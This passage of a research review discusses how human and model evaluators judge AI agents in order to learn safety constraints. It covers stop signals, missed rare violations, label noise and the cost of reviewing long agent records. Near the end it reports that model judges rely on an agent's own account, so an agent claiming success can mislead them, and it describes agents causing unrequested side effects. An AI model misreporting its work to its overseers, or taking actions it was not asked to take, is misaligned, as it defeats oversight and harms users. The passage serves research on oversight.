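The sum is the danger that the person expects from state s onwards, given how they think the agent behaves. The constants α and γ describe the person's caution, and γ controls how far ahead they look.

Suppose α is 1 and the car will commit a single violation, with a cost of 1, 20 steps from now. Someone with a γ of 0.8 has about a 1% chance of stopping the car now, while someone with a γ of 0.98 has a 49% chance. A stop at step 392 could therefore be a reaction to the violation at step 412, and an algorithm that attributed the stop to step 392 itself would learn the wrong rule.

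Poletti and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in an area with five hazards. A script gave feedback ten times in each of 100 rounds. The trained robot earned about five times as much reward as the best one trained without feedback. The test favoured the method because the script followed the same formula that the algorithm assumed.

They also asked 100 volunteers whether and when they would stop the robot in nine videos of 5,000 steps each. The moments people chose varied widely within the same video. With a suitable γ, the formula came close to the typical stopping time in three of the four videos for which the paper shows results. An algorithm that learns from several people would probably have to estimate each person's caution, which takes more answers.

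A stop also gives little information about other routes the agent could have taken. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a stop as a comparison between a trajectory that ends there and the same trajectory allowed to continue. The paper proves that comparisons between different trajectories leave less uncertainty about the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise classes emergency stops as a supplement that can't teach a reward model on its own. Poletti and colleagues' robot had an easier problem, since it was given its reward and had to learn only where the hazards were. It also learned from the episodes in which nobody pressed the button.

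Telling the system to stop takes almost no effort, but the evaluator has to watch closely in real time. They can't speed up a physical robot as they could a recording, or rewind to check what they saw.

### Saying which steps mattered

People who compare two segments could also explain their choice. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the evaluator picks the better segment and marks the steps in both that led to that choice. During training, the algorithm calculates which steps most affect the reward model's scores and penalises the model when these differ from the marked steps. This helps with credit assignment.

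Karalus tested this on three simulated robots, with 700 comparisons per run and segments of up to 50 steps. All three robots performed better on average during training with the marks, but the difference was clear only for the hopping robot. The robots eventually performed equally well with or without the marks, so the benefit was faster learning.

The evaluator was a script whose marks came from an analysis of a policy that had already learned the task. A person might mark the moment when a robot falls rather than the bad landing that caused it. But Karalus also simulated several kinds of human error in the preferences, and the marks still helped or at least did no harm.

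Karalus concedes that marking steps takes more mental effort but did not measure how much. White and colleagues' participants took 6.9 seconds to choose between two clips. If marking the important steps took another seven seconds, the algorithm would have to learn from half as many comparisons to keep the total human time the same. Marking a few steps should be quicker than drawing the curves that Rahtz and colleagues asked for, but if it added 30 seconds per pair, it would save human time only if the algorithm needed fewer than a fifth as many comparisons.

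## What happens when evaluators miss a violation?

Most of the experiments so far used a script as the evaluator, and it detects every violation. People get tired and distracted, and can easily overlook half a second of dangerous driving in an otherwise uneventful recording. RLSF's guarantee that it never underestimates danger assumes error-free verdicts, so it matters how often people miss violations and which ones they miss.

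### How often people miss rare events

Much of the evidence comes from research on airport security and radiology. In a visual search experiment, people look at a series of pictures and report whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

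WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, gave an example based on Jeremy Wolfe's experiments. If 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain a weapon, a typical participant misses about four of the weapons. If the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000, the participant misses eight or nine.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared how people search when about half the pictures contain a target with how they search when only 2% to 5% do. They note that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raises miss rates in this field from 10% to 30–40% or more. People can still tell rare targets from other objects about as well, but they want more evidence before they report one. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because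 smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

Inattention probably contributes too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Long sessions make inattention worse. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for two hours and missed more of its occasional double jumps after the first half hour than during it.

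People can miss most of the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, so an evaluator who sees plenty of speeding could still overlook a violation that occurs once in a thousand drives.

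### How closely does this resemble watching an agent?

*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reports the experiment closest to judging a simulated car. Licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that required an immediate response. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in another. The drivers missed about twice the proportion of hazards when hazards were rare.

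A separate group of 48 drivers had rated how dangerous each clip looked. When participants received feedback after every clip, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of the hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter, at least doubling the misses even there. In another version, where participants could correct their answers, the increase for the most dangerous quarter fell to six points and was not statistically significant. Some misses were apparently slips of the finger, which an evaluator who can change a verdict would avoid.

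Participants in these experiments often learn after each picture whether they were right. Someone judging an agent to teach it an unknown constraint gets no such feedback, because nobody else has the answer. Caruso and colleagues found that trial-by-trial feedback makes the effect larger, so laboratory results may overstate the problem. In Song and Wolfe's data, the effect was less than half as large without feedback.

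In some classification tasks without feedback, people widen their definition of a category as examples of it become rare. Song and Wolfe found no sign of this for road hazards. If it did happen, an evaluator would start to call milder driving unsafe as the agent improved, and the tolerance that TraCeS is meant to learn would shift during training.

Other differences could raise or lower the miss rate. A violation in a recording usually lasts several frames, and the evaluator can replay it. But participants in a search experiment know what they are looking for and don't have to search for hundreds of hours. Miss rates of 10% to 40% are therefore plausible for people judging long drives, but they were not measured on that task.

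It also isn't clear what counts as rare in a continuous recording. If segments are the length that makes each verdict most informative, about half contain a violation, which might prevent the low-prevalence effect. But if the effect depends on how much uneventful footage people watch, choosing that length won't help.

### What missed violations do to RLSF

If evaluators label as safe a share q of the segments containing hazard B, RLSF's estimate of B's safety is q instead of zero. RLSF still marks B unsafe until q passes its cutoff of 50%.

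In the earlier example, every drive begins with the car leaving a parking space (A), and in 60% of drives the car later runs a red light (B):

| Red-light drives the evaluator misses | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0 | A wrongly marked unsafe |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.30 | Both correct |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.60 | B wrongly marked safe |

A moderate number of misses helps here because it offsets RLSF's excessive caution about A. This benefit is luck, but it shows that RLSF can work with a fairly careless evaluator as long as people notice each kind of hazard more often than not.

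The guarantee therefore fails first for hazards that are hard to see. Evaluators who miss 20% of violations on average could be catching every crash but missing most close merges. RLSF would then learn that the crashes are unsafe but treat the merges as safe.

Whether RLSF marks a hazard unsafe also depends on when the hazard first appears, because RLSF keeps its old verdicts. Suppose people miss a hazard in 10% of 1,000 early drives, when it is common, and in 70% of 500 later drives, when it is rare. Overall, they miss it in 30% of drives, so RLSF still marks it unsafe. A hazard that first appears late in training, when people miss it 70% of the time, has no early verdicts to keep it marked unsafe. If it also earns reward, the agent will learn to repeat it. The hazard might then become common enough for people to notice, unless novelty sampling has already stopped showing them those drives.

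Misses also weaken requirements that a certain share of drives be safe. TraCeS aims for nine acceptable drives out of ten. If evaluators miss 40% of the unacceptable ones at random, a policy could appear to meet that target when one drive in six is unacceptable.

The final check of a trained agent takes longer too. If the evaluator misses a share q of unsafe drives, showing that fewer than 1% are unsafe takes 300/(1 − q) drives judged safe, instead of 300. When q is 40%, that is 500 drives, or about 14 hours of watching. When q is 73%, the miss rate for the rarest items in the baggage game, it is about 1,100 drives, or 31 hours.

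### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Low and colleagues tested their method, TraCeS, by flipping some of the script's safety labels at random, and Gong and colleagues did the same with theirs, PreSa. The table shows the resulting average costs as multiples of the budget, so anything above 1 is over budget.

| Task | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa, ball running | 0.09 | – | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
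| PreSa, ball circling | 0.03 | – | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| PreSa, drone running | 0.33 | – | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| PreSa, drone circling | 0.72 | – | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| TraCeS, Ant | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.69 | – |
| TraCeS, Hopper | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.96 | – |
| TraCeS, AntRun | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.03 | – |
| TraCeS, CarRun | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.10 | – |

PreSa performed well when 10% of the safety labels were wrong, but exceeded the budget on two of the four tasks when 30% were. When Gong and colleagues flipped preferences instead, all four agents stayed within budget even at 30%, but the circling drone earned only a third of its usual reward. Evaluators' mistakes about safety therefore appear to make PreSa less safe, while mistakes about progress mostly make it worse at its task.

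A given error rate does more damage when most segments are unsafe. With a budget of 10, the ball-running data contained 4,045 safe segments and 15,955 unsafe ones. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves about 2,800 correct "safe" labels and adds about 4,800 false ones, so most of the behaviour that PreSa learns to repeat is unsafe. In the ball-circling task, however, the ball stayed within budget despite a similar imbalance.

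Low and colleagues describe TraCeS as robust to moderate noise. This is fair for three of the four tasks, but the hopping robot was already over budget when 5% of the labels were wrong. They expect noise to make TraCeS more cautious, and the AntRun agent did lose 37% of its reward at 20% noise, but it still went slightly over budget. The results also varied a lot between runs.

Random label flips are probably easier for a learning system to handle than human mistakes. In the TraCeS tests, a script labelled each trajectory at many points, and each label could flip separately, so a wrong "safe" label in a run of "unsafe" ones conflicts with its neighbours. A person who overlooks the moment when a drive became unacceptable would also get all the later labels wrong, and no other label in that drive would conflict with them. Random flips also spread errors evenly over all hazards, so even at 30%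 noise each hazard is labelled correctly most of the time. The tests don't cover a single hazard that people usually miss, which would be the most dangerous case for RLSF.

### Human and simulated labels compared

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on both human and simulated comparisons, and the results give a rough idea of how much extra feedback might be needed to make up for human mistakes. In the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. In the Atari games, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Possible reasons for the difference include mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and contractors working at uneven rates, which left too many labels on some parts of the game.

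People sometimes did better than the script. Their instructions were to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, and their answers taught it more than the script's did. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent they trained outperformed one trained on the true score.

If the same ratios held for safety, the number of simulated verdicts would have to be up to twice as high. That is probably optimistic for rare violations, because these people compared clips of one to two seconds, which left little time for their attention to drift. Each task also had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight robot tasks.

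Christiano and colleagues also built human error into their algorithm by assuming that 10% of answers are random. A safety classifier could do something similar. If P is its estimate that a segment is safe and people miss a share q of unsafe segments, the probability of a "safe" verdict is

P + q × (1 − P)

With this formula, a few "safe" verdicts no longer count as proof that a hazard is harmless. But someone has to estimate q, and a single average would underestimate it for the hazards that are hardest to see.

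### Is it worth asking three people?

The obvious remedy is to have several people judge each segment. If three reviewers each miss 20% of violations independently, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.2³, or 0.8%. They also make false accusations, so the way their verdicts are combined matters. Suppose each wrongly objects to 5% of safe segments:

| Rule | Violations missed | Safe segments called unsafe |
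|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, unsafe if anyone objects | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Reviewing each trajectory three times takes three times as long. For 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, the time spent just watching rises from 28 hours to 83. If one objection is enough to label a segment unsafe, later reviewers can skip segments that someone has already called unsafe, but this saves little time once the agent is mostly safe.

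Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they watch the same footage and the same violations are hard for all of them to see. Suppose three-quarters of violations are easy, and each reviewer misses 2% of those, while the rest are hard and each reviewer misses 74%. Each reviewer still misses 20% on average, but all three miss about 10%, rather than the 0.8% expected if their mistakes were independent. The extra reviews could still be worthwhile for RLSF, because they reduce the misses on hard violations from 74% to 41%, which is just low enough for it to mark those violations unsafe.

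Having evaluators work in pairs may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including one in which two people searched together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. People who judge an agent could get similar bursts of recordings from early in training, when violations were common. These recordings would also show how many known violations each person misses, but not how many new kinds they would miss.

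Checking only suspicious labels takes much less time than repeating every judgement. After an early version of their Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues looked for mistakes in its 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting them. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Judging every frame again at the Pong overseer's speed would have taken almost four and a half hours.

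Checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label helped find labelling mistakes. This works when most labels for a hazard are right, because the Blocker can learn the rule from those and disagree with the wrong ones. If people miss a hazard most of the time, the Blocker will learn to miss it too, and there will be no disagreement to investigate.

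## What does it cost to judge the long task records of AI agents?

Most of the people in the studies so far watched clips or looked at pictures. Agents built on language models leave records that take much longer to review. Such an agent might plan a trip or repair a program by writing messages, running commands and clicking through web pages. The record of its work, called a trajectory, contains every message, command and click, along with the search results, error messages and screenshots that came back. People have to read much of this, so they can't play it back at ten steps a second.

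Several projects from 2025 and 2026 report how long it takes to judge an agent's task records. Their figures range from 20 minutes to more than seven hours per record, largely because the projects count different work.

### What the hours covered

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the labelling costs of six datasets, including its own, at an assumed $20 per hour of human time. The most expensive is *TRAIL* (2025), in which people marked every error they found in 148 records. Each record took about 115 minutes, or $38. Finding the errors took 35 of those minutes, and four further rounds of checking took 20 minutes each. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites TRAIL for the claim that people need about two hours to annotate the record of a software task, but that figure includes the checking, and the first annotator needed only 40 minutes.

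For the Who&When dataset, three experts identified the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures. Together they spent 84.3 hours, or 27.5 minutes per record. Ma and colleagues, who put the cost at about $9 per record, mistakenly describe the 27.5 minutes as the time per annotator.

Some datasets avoid most of the human work. In one, an expert writes down the expected course of each task once, and a program compares it with every record of that task, about eight on average. This might suit safety training, where an agent attempts the same tasks many times. MAADBench takes almost no human effort to label, because its agents solve generated puzzles with known answers and a program can check each step. But such a program, like the scripted evaluator in the robot experiments, can't help when nobody has managed to write the rule down.

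Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, asked the simpler question of whether an agent had completed its task in a browser, desktop program or phone app. Three annotators judged each of 1,128 records independently. Senior reviewers settled the disagreements and re-examined 373 candidates for a set of difficult records. The work took roughly 800 hours, or 43 minutes per record. Even if the initial judgments had taken all 800 hours, each would have averaged only 14 minutes, so judging whether a task was completed seems to take much less time than listing errors.

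*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest figure, 7.15 hours for each of 850 recordings. Professional annotators spent four of those hours on work other than judging. They designed a task and then carried it out themselves while software recorded the screen. The recordings average just under 12 minutes, so most of the four hours presumably went into design and preparation.

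Reviewing took the other 3.15 hours, about 16 times the length of the recording, compared with 24 times for the annotators of robot videos in *RoboGaze*. In one stage, which comes close to a single verdict, reviewers took 15 minutes per recording to confirm that it did not satisfy a similar but different instruction and to say what kind of mistake it would be. They may have been quick because comparing the two instructions showed them what to look for.

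The table adds two projects that the next parts describe more fully, and prices all the human time at $20 an hour.

| Dataset | What the time covered | Time per record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | One person marks every error, then four rounds of checking | 115 minutes | $38 |
| Who&When | Three people find the agent and step responsible and settle disagreements | 27.5 minutes | $9 |
| Counsel | One person checks errors that a model has already flagged | 20 to 30 minutes | $7 to $10 |
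| LongRCA Bench | One person finds the agent and step responsible | 30 to 40 minutes | $10 to $13 |
| OSReward | Three people say whether the task succeeded, and others review the hard cases | 43 minutes | $14 |
| AgentHorizon | Reviewers check a recording in three stages | 189 minutes | $63 |

The assumed wage is probably too low for some of this work. Counsel's three annotators each had over ten years of experience in data science.

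The times are also too short for people to have read everything. The records in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) average about 182,000 characters, or around 30,000 words. Reading one in full at 250 words a minute would take two hours, yet annotators typically needed 30 to 40 minutes. Skimming or skipping much of a record is sensible when it contains pages of program output, but it also gives annotators many chances to miss something.

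### Why the cause is harder to find than the failure

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 records of failed tasks, half of them longer than 145 steps. Most of the tasks involved several agents working together. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science read the records, knowing that each task had failed. They had to name the agent responsible and the root step, which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired.

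In one record, a user asks for a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At step 73 of 223, the agent in charge of accommodation starts recording nightly prices as if they covered two nights. It then recommends a flat at $317 for the whole stay. The planning agent divides up the rest of the budget, and a checking agent approves the result. Near the end, the managing agent corrects a sum in the food budget but not the price of the flat. Two nights actually cost $634 and the flights cost $596, a total of $1,230, so the user is over budget before buying any food.

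A reader who works out the true cost of the finished plan knows that it failed. Finding the cause means going back through the record and choosing between several candidates:

- The search results at step 72 didn't say whether the prices were per night.
- The accommodation agent misread a price for the first time at step 73.
- It misread the price of the flat it later recommended at step 74.
- The checking agent then failed to catch the mistake.

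Under the definition, the answer is step 73. To be sure, a reader has to rule out all earlier steps and confirm that no later agent repaired the error. In LongRCA Bench, the root step comes a median of 48 steps before the end of the record, and more than 100 steps before the end in 28% of records.

The students often disagreed. Two or more of them annotated 294 of the records, which gives 310 pairs of answers. The two students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs and the same agent in 66.1%. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. Only 10% of pairs differed by one to five steps, so most disagreements were probably about which event mattered, not exactly where it began. When two students blamed different agents, the median gap between their chosen steps was 42 steps.

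Annotators agree much more often on whether a task succeeded than on which step to pick out. In OSReward, all three annotators gave the same verdict on 75% of records, and any two agreed 83% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because two people guessing would agree on about half of yes-or-no questions but almost never on one step out of 145. Still, the students in LongRCA Bench had two advantages, since they already knew that the task had failed and had practised on 100 other records.

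Some failures don't have a single cause. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,674 records of web-searching agents that had apparently given wrong answers, and kept 1,243. One reason for discarding a record was that several independent errors had contributed about equally to the failure.

Agents also take wrong steps in tasks they go on to complete. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the failed actions in MAADBench happened in puzzles that the agents still solved. A person who looks only at the outcome would miss all of these.

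An AI system can sometimes learn a safety constraint without anyone identifying the root cause of a violation. If an agent deletes a customer's files because it misread a message 50 steps earlier, the deletion is the unsafe step, and people would probably agree on where it is. But if evaluators have to mark the first unsafe step, one may choose the deletion and another the misreading, so their labels conflict on whether the misreading was safe. A single verdict on the whole record avoids that conflict but doesn't identify which step was unsafe.

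### Letting a model read the record first

Since people can't read everything, several projects have a language model go through the records first. In Counsel, model judges examined each step of customer-service and data-analysis tasks and flagged possible errors. People then reviewed the 225 records with at least one flag, marking each flag as correct, correctly placed but poorly explained, or unwarranted. Review took about 20 minutes per customer-service record and 30 minutes per data-analysis record.

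The annotators agreed with the best model judge on where an error occurred 88% of the time and with its explanation 65% of the time, so they evidently didn't approve everything it suggested. They were also fairly consistent with one another. On 15 records that all three reviewed, their agreement score was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect.

Counsel can't show whether people catch errors that the model fails to flag. Pisupati and colleagues left out records without flags because reviewers would have had to search them for errors from scratch. As they acknowledge, this design favours precision (the share of flags that are right) over recall (the share of errors that get a flag), but recall is usually the bigger worry for safety.

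SearchAuditor's records are even longer, averaging 65,100 tokens, which is close to 50,000 words or more than three hours of reading. Three-quarters of the text is tool output, mostly from searches and web pages. Liang and colleagues gave each record and the correct answer to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to propose a few passages where the error might be. An annotator then checked the proposals and could move, relabel or reject them.

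The risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. An annotator who receives three suspicious passages will naturally read those carefully and skim the rest. If the real error is elsewhere, the annotator may settle for the least bad suggestion. In SearchAuditor, the model processed every record first, and only one person then labelled each, so nobody can tell how many labels would have differed without the model.

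In TRAIL, reviewers checked other people's labels on 63 records and changed them on only 5% to 6% of the steps. TRAIL treats this as a sign of high agreement, but reviewers who start from somebody else's labels may leave mistakes in place. The students in LongRCA Bench, who worked independently, disagreed far more often, although they had a harder question to answer.

A proper test of anchoring would use records with known errors, only some of which the model had flagged. One group of people would see the flags and another would not. If the first group found fewer of the unflagged errors, the difference would measure the harm from anchoring. Everyone in Counsel and SearchAuditor saw the model's suggestions, so neither allows this comparison.

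*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could make such a test easier to run. A model answers the same questions about each step as the human annotator, in three to five seconds per record and for a fraction of a cent. The tool records whether each answer came from a person or a model, and a model's suggestion never replaces a person's decision. Huang and colleagues report that two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers, but the sample is small and agreement doesn't show that either model is right. They don't report how much time the suggestions save people.

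Zhang and colleagues were more cautious in LongRCA Bench. They had a model summarise what happened in each part of a record, but told it not to judge what had caused the failure. Annotators could use the summaries to navigate the record, but had to base their answers on the original text. This should make them less likely to anchor on one suspected cause, though they may still skip the crucial step if its summary is bland.

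### Can a model give the verdict?

Lù and colleagues tested whether models could judge records without human help. Their annotators designed pairs of tasks that differed in one requirement, and recorded themselves doing both. Matching each recording with the other task's instruction produces a record that looks competent but has one detail wrong. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon during one of the 115 steps.

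The best of the 11 models was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could select which screenshots to open. On the 528 hardest cases, it rejected 90% of the mismatched records but accepted only 72% of the correct ones. It cost about 40 cents per record, compared with $5 for a 15-minute human check at $20 an hour.

The results on harmful side effects are the most relevant to safety. In these records, the person achieves the goal but also does something unrequested that creates cost, risk or exposure, such as posting an update to a company-wide channel. GPT-5.5 rejected the record and named the problem as a side effect in 24% of 232 cases. No other model in this comparison did so in more than 12%.

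GPT-5.5 may have noticed more than a quarter of the side effects, because it got no credit for rejecting a record under the wrong heading. But the heading matters for learning a safety constraint, because a judge that confuses a harmless misunderstanding with a harmful action would teach an agent to treat them alike. Some judges also missed side effects altogether. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted the record with the company-wide post.

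Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on OSReward and found that they were too lenient. The best model judged 89.7% of records correctly. Overall, two-thirds of the models' mistakes were accepting a task that the agent had not finished. The judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 23% of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that claims success can therefore mislead a judge even when the record contains evidence of failure.

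Models did worst on the records that people also found difficult. Sun and colleagues built a set of 284 hard cases, mostly from records on which the human annotators had disagreed. The best model judged 69.7% of them correctly, which is no better than answering "fail" every time, because 70% of these tasks had failed. A majority vote among three models was only about one percentage point better than the best single model, since the models tended to make the same mistakes. Models may therefore be least reliable on the records where annotators most need help.

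Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the error rates are probably lower now. The way that errors affect human effort stays the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records contain a violation, a judge detects violations as often as GPT-5.5 rejected mismatched records, and a person needs half an hour per record:

| | Records to read | Hours | Violations nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
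| A person reads everything | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| A person reads only what the model rejects | 313 | 156 | 5 |

The model saves 344 hours for about $400. It misses five violations among the 687 records it accepted, or one in 137. A person checking accepted records at random would need about 69 hours to find one. As with human misses, the five do the most damage if they are all of one kind, such as messages to the wrong people.

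### From judged records to learned constraints

These projects use human labels to measure how well agents work, or how well models judge them, and none of them trains a safety constraint from people's verdicts. Lù and colleagues say that their benchmark does not test whether a task is dangerous in itself. In OSReward, only one of the 440 successful records had a serious and lasting side effect, and Sun and colleagues removed that record as a safety concern.

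OSReward includes two models trained to judge whole records, but they were trained to judge task success, using other models' verdicts. Training required about 70,000 records, which would have taken people about 50,000 hours to label at 43 minutes each. Sun and colleagues instead had several strong models judge each record and kept only the records on which nearly all the models agreed. The larger of the two trained judges was right on 85.6% of the human-labelled records, at a small fraction of the cost of the best commercial models.

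The same shortcut would be riskier for safety, because filtering by agreement removes the doubtful records, which show where the limit lies, and keeps any mistake that all the models share. People would still have to judge some records themselves, at least to find those shared mistakes.

The methods developed for simulated robots suggest how much human time it might take to learn a constraint for language-model agents, though they may not work for such agents at all. For TraCeS, 1,000 labelled trajectories were enough, which is about 28 hours of watching. Reading 1,000 agent records at half an hour each would take 500 hours. TraCeS also ideally requires evaluators to agree on when a record became unacceptable, which may be hard if the harm develops gradually over a hundred steps.
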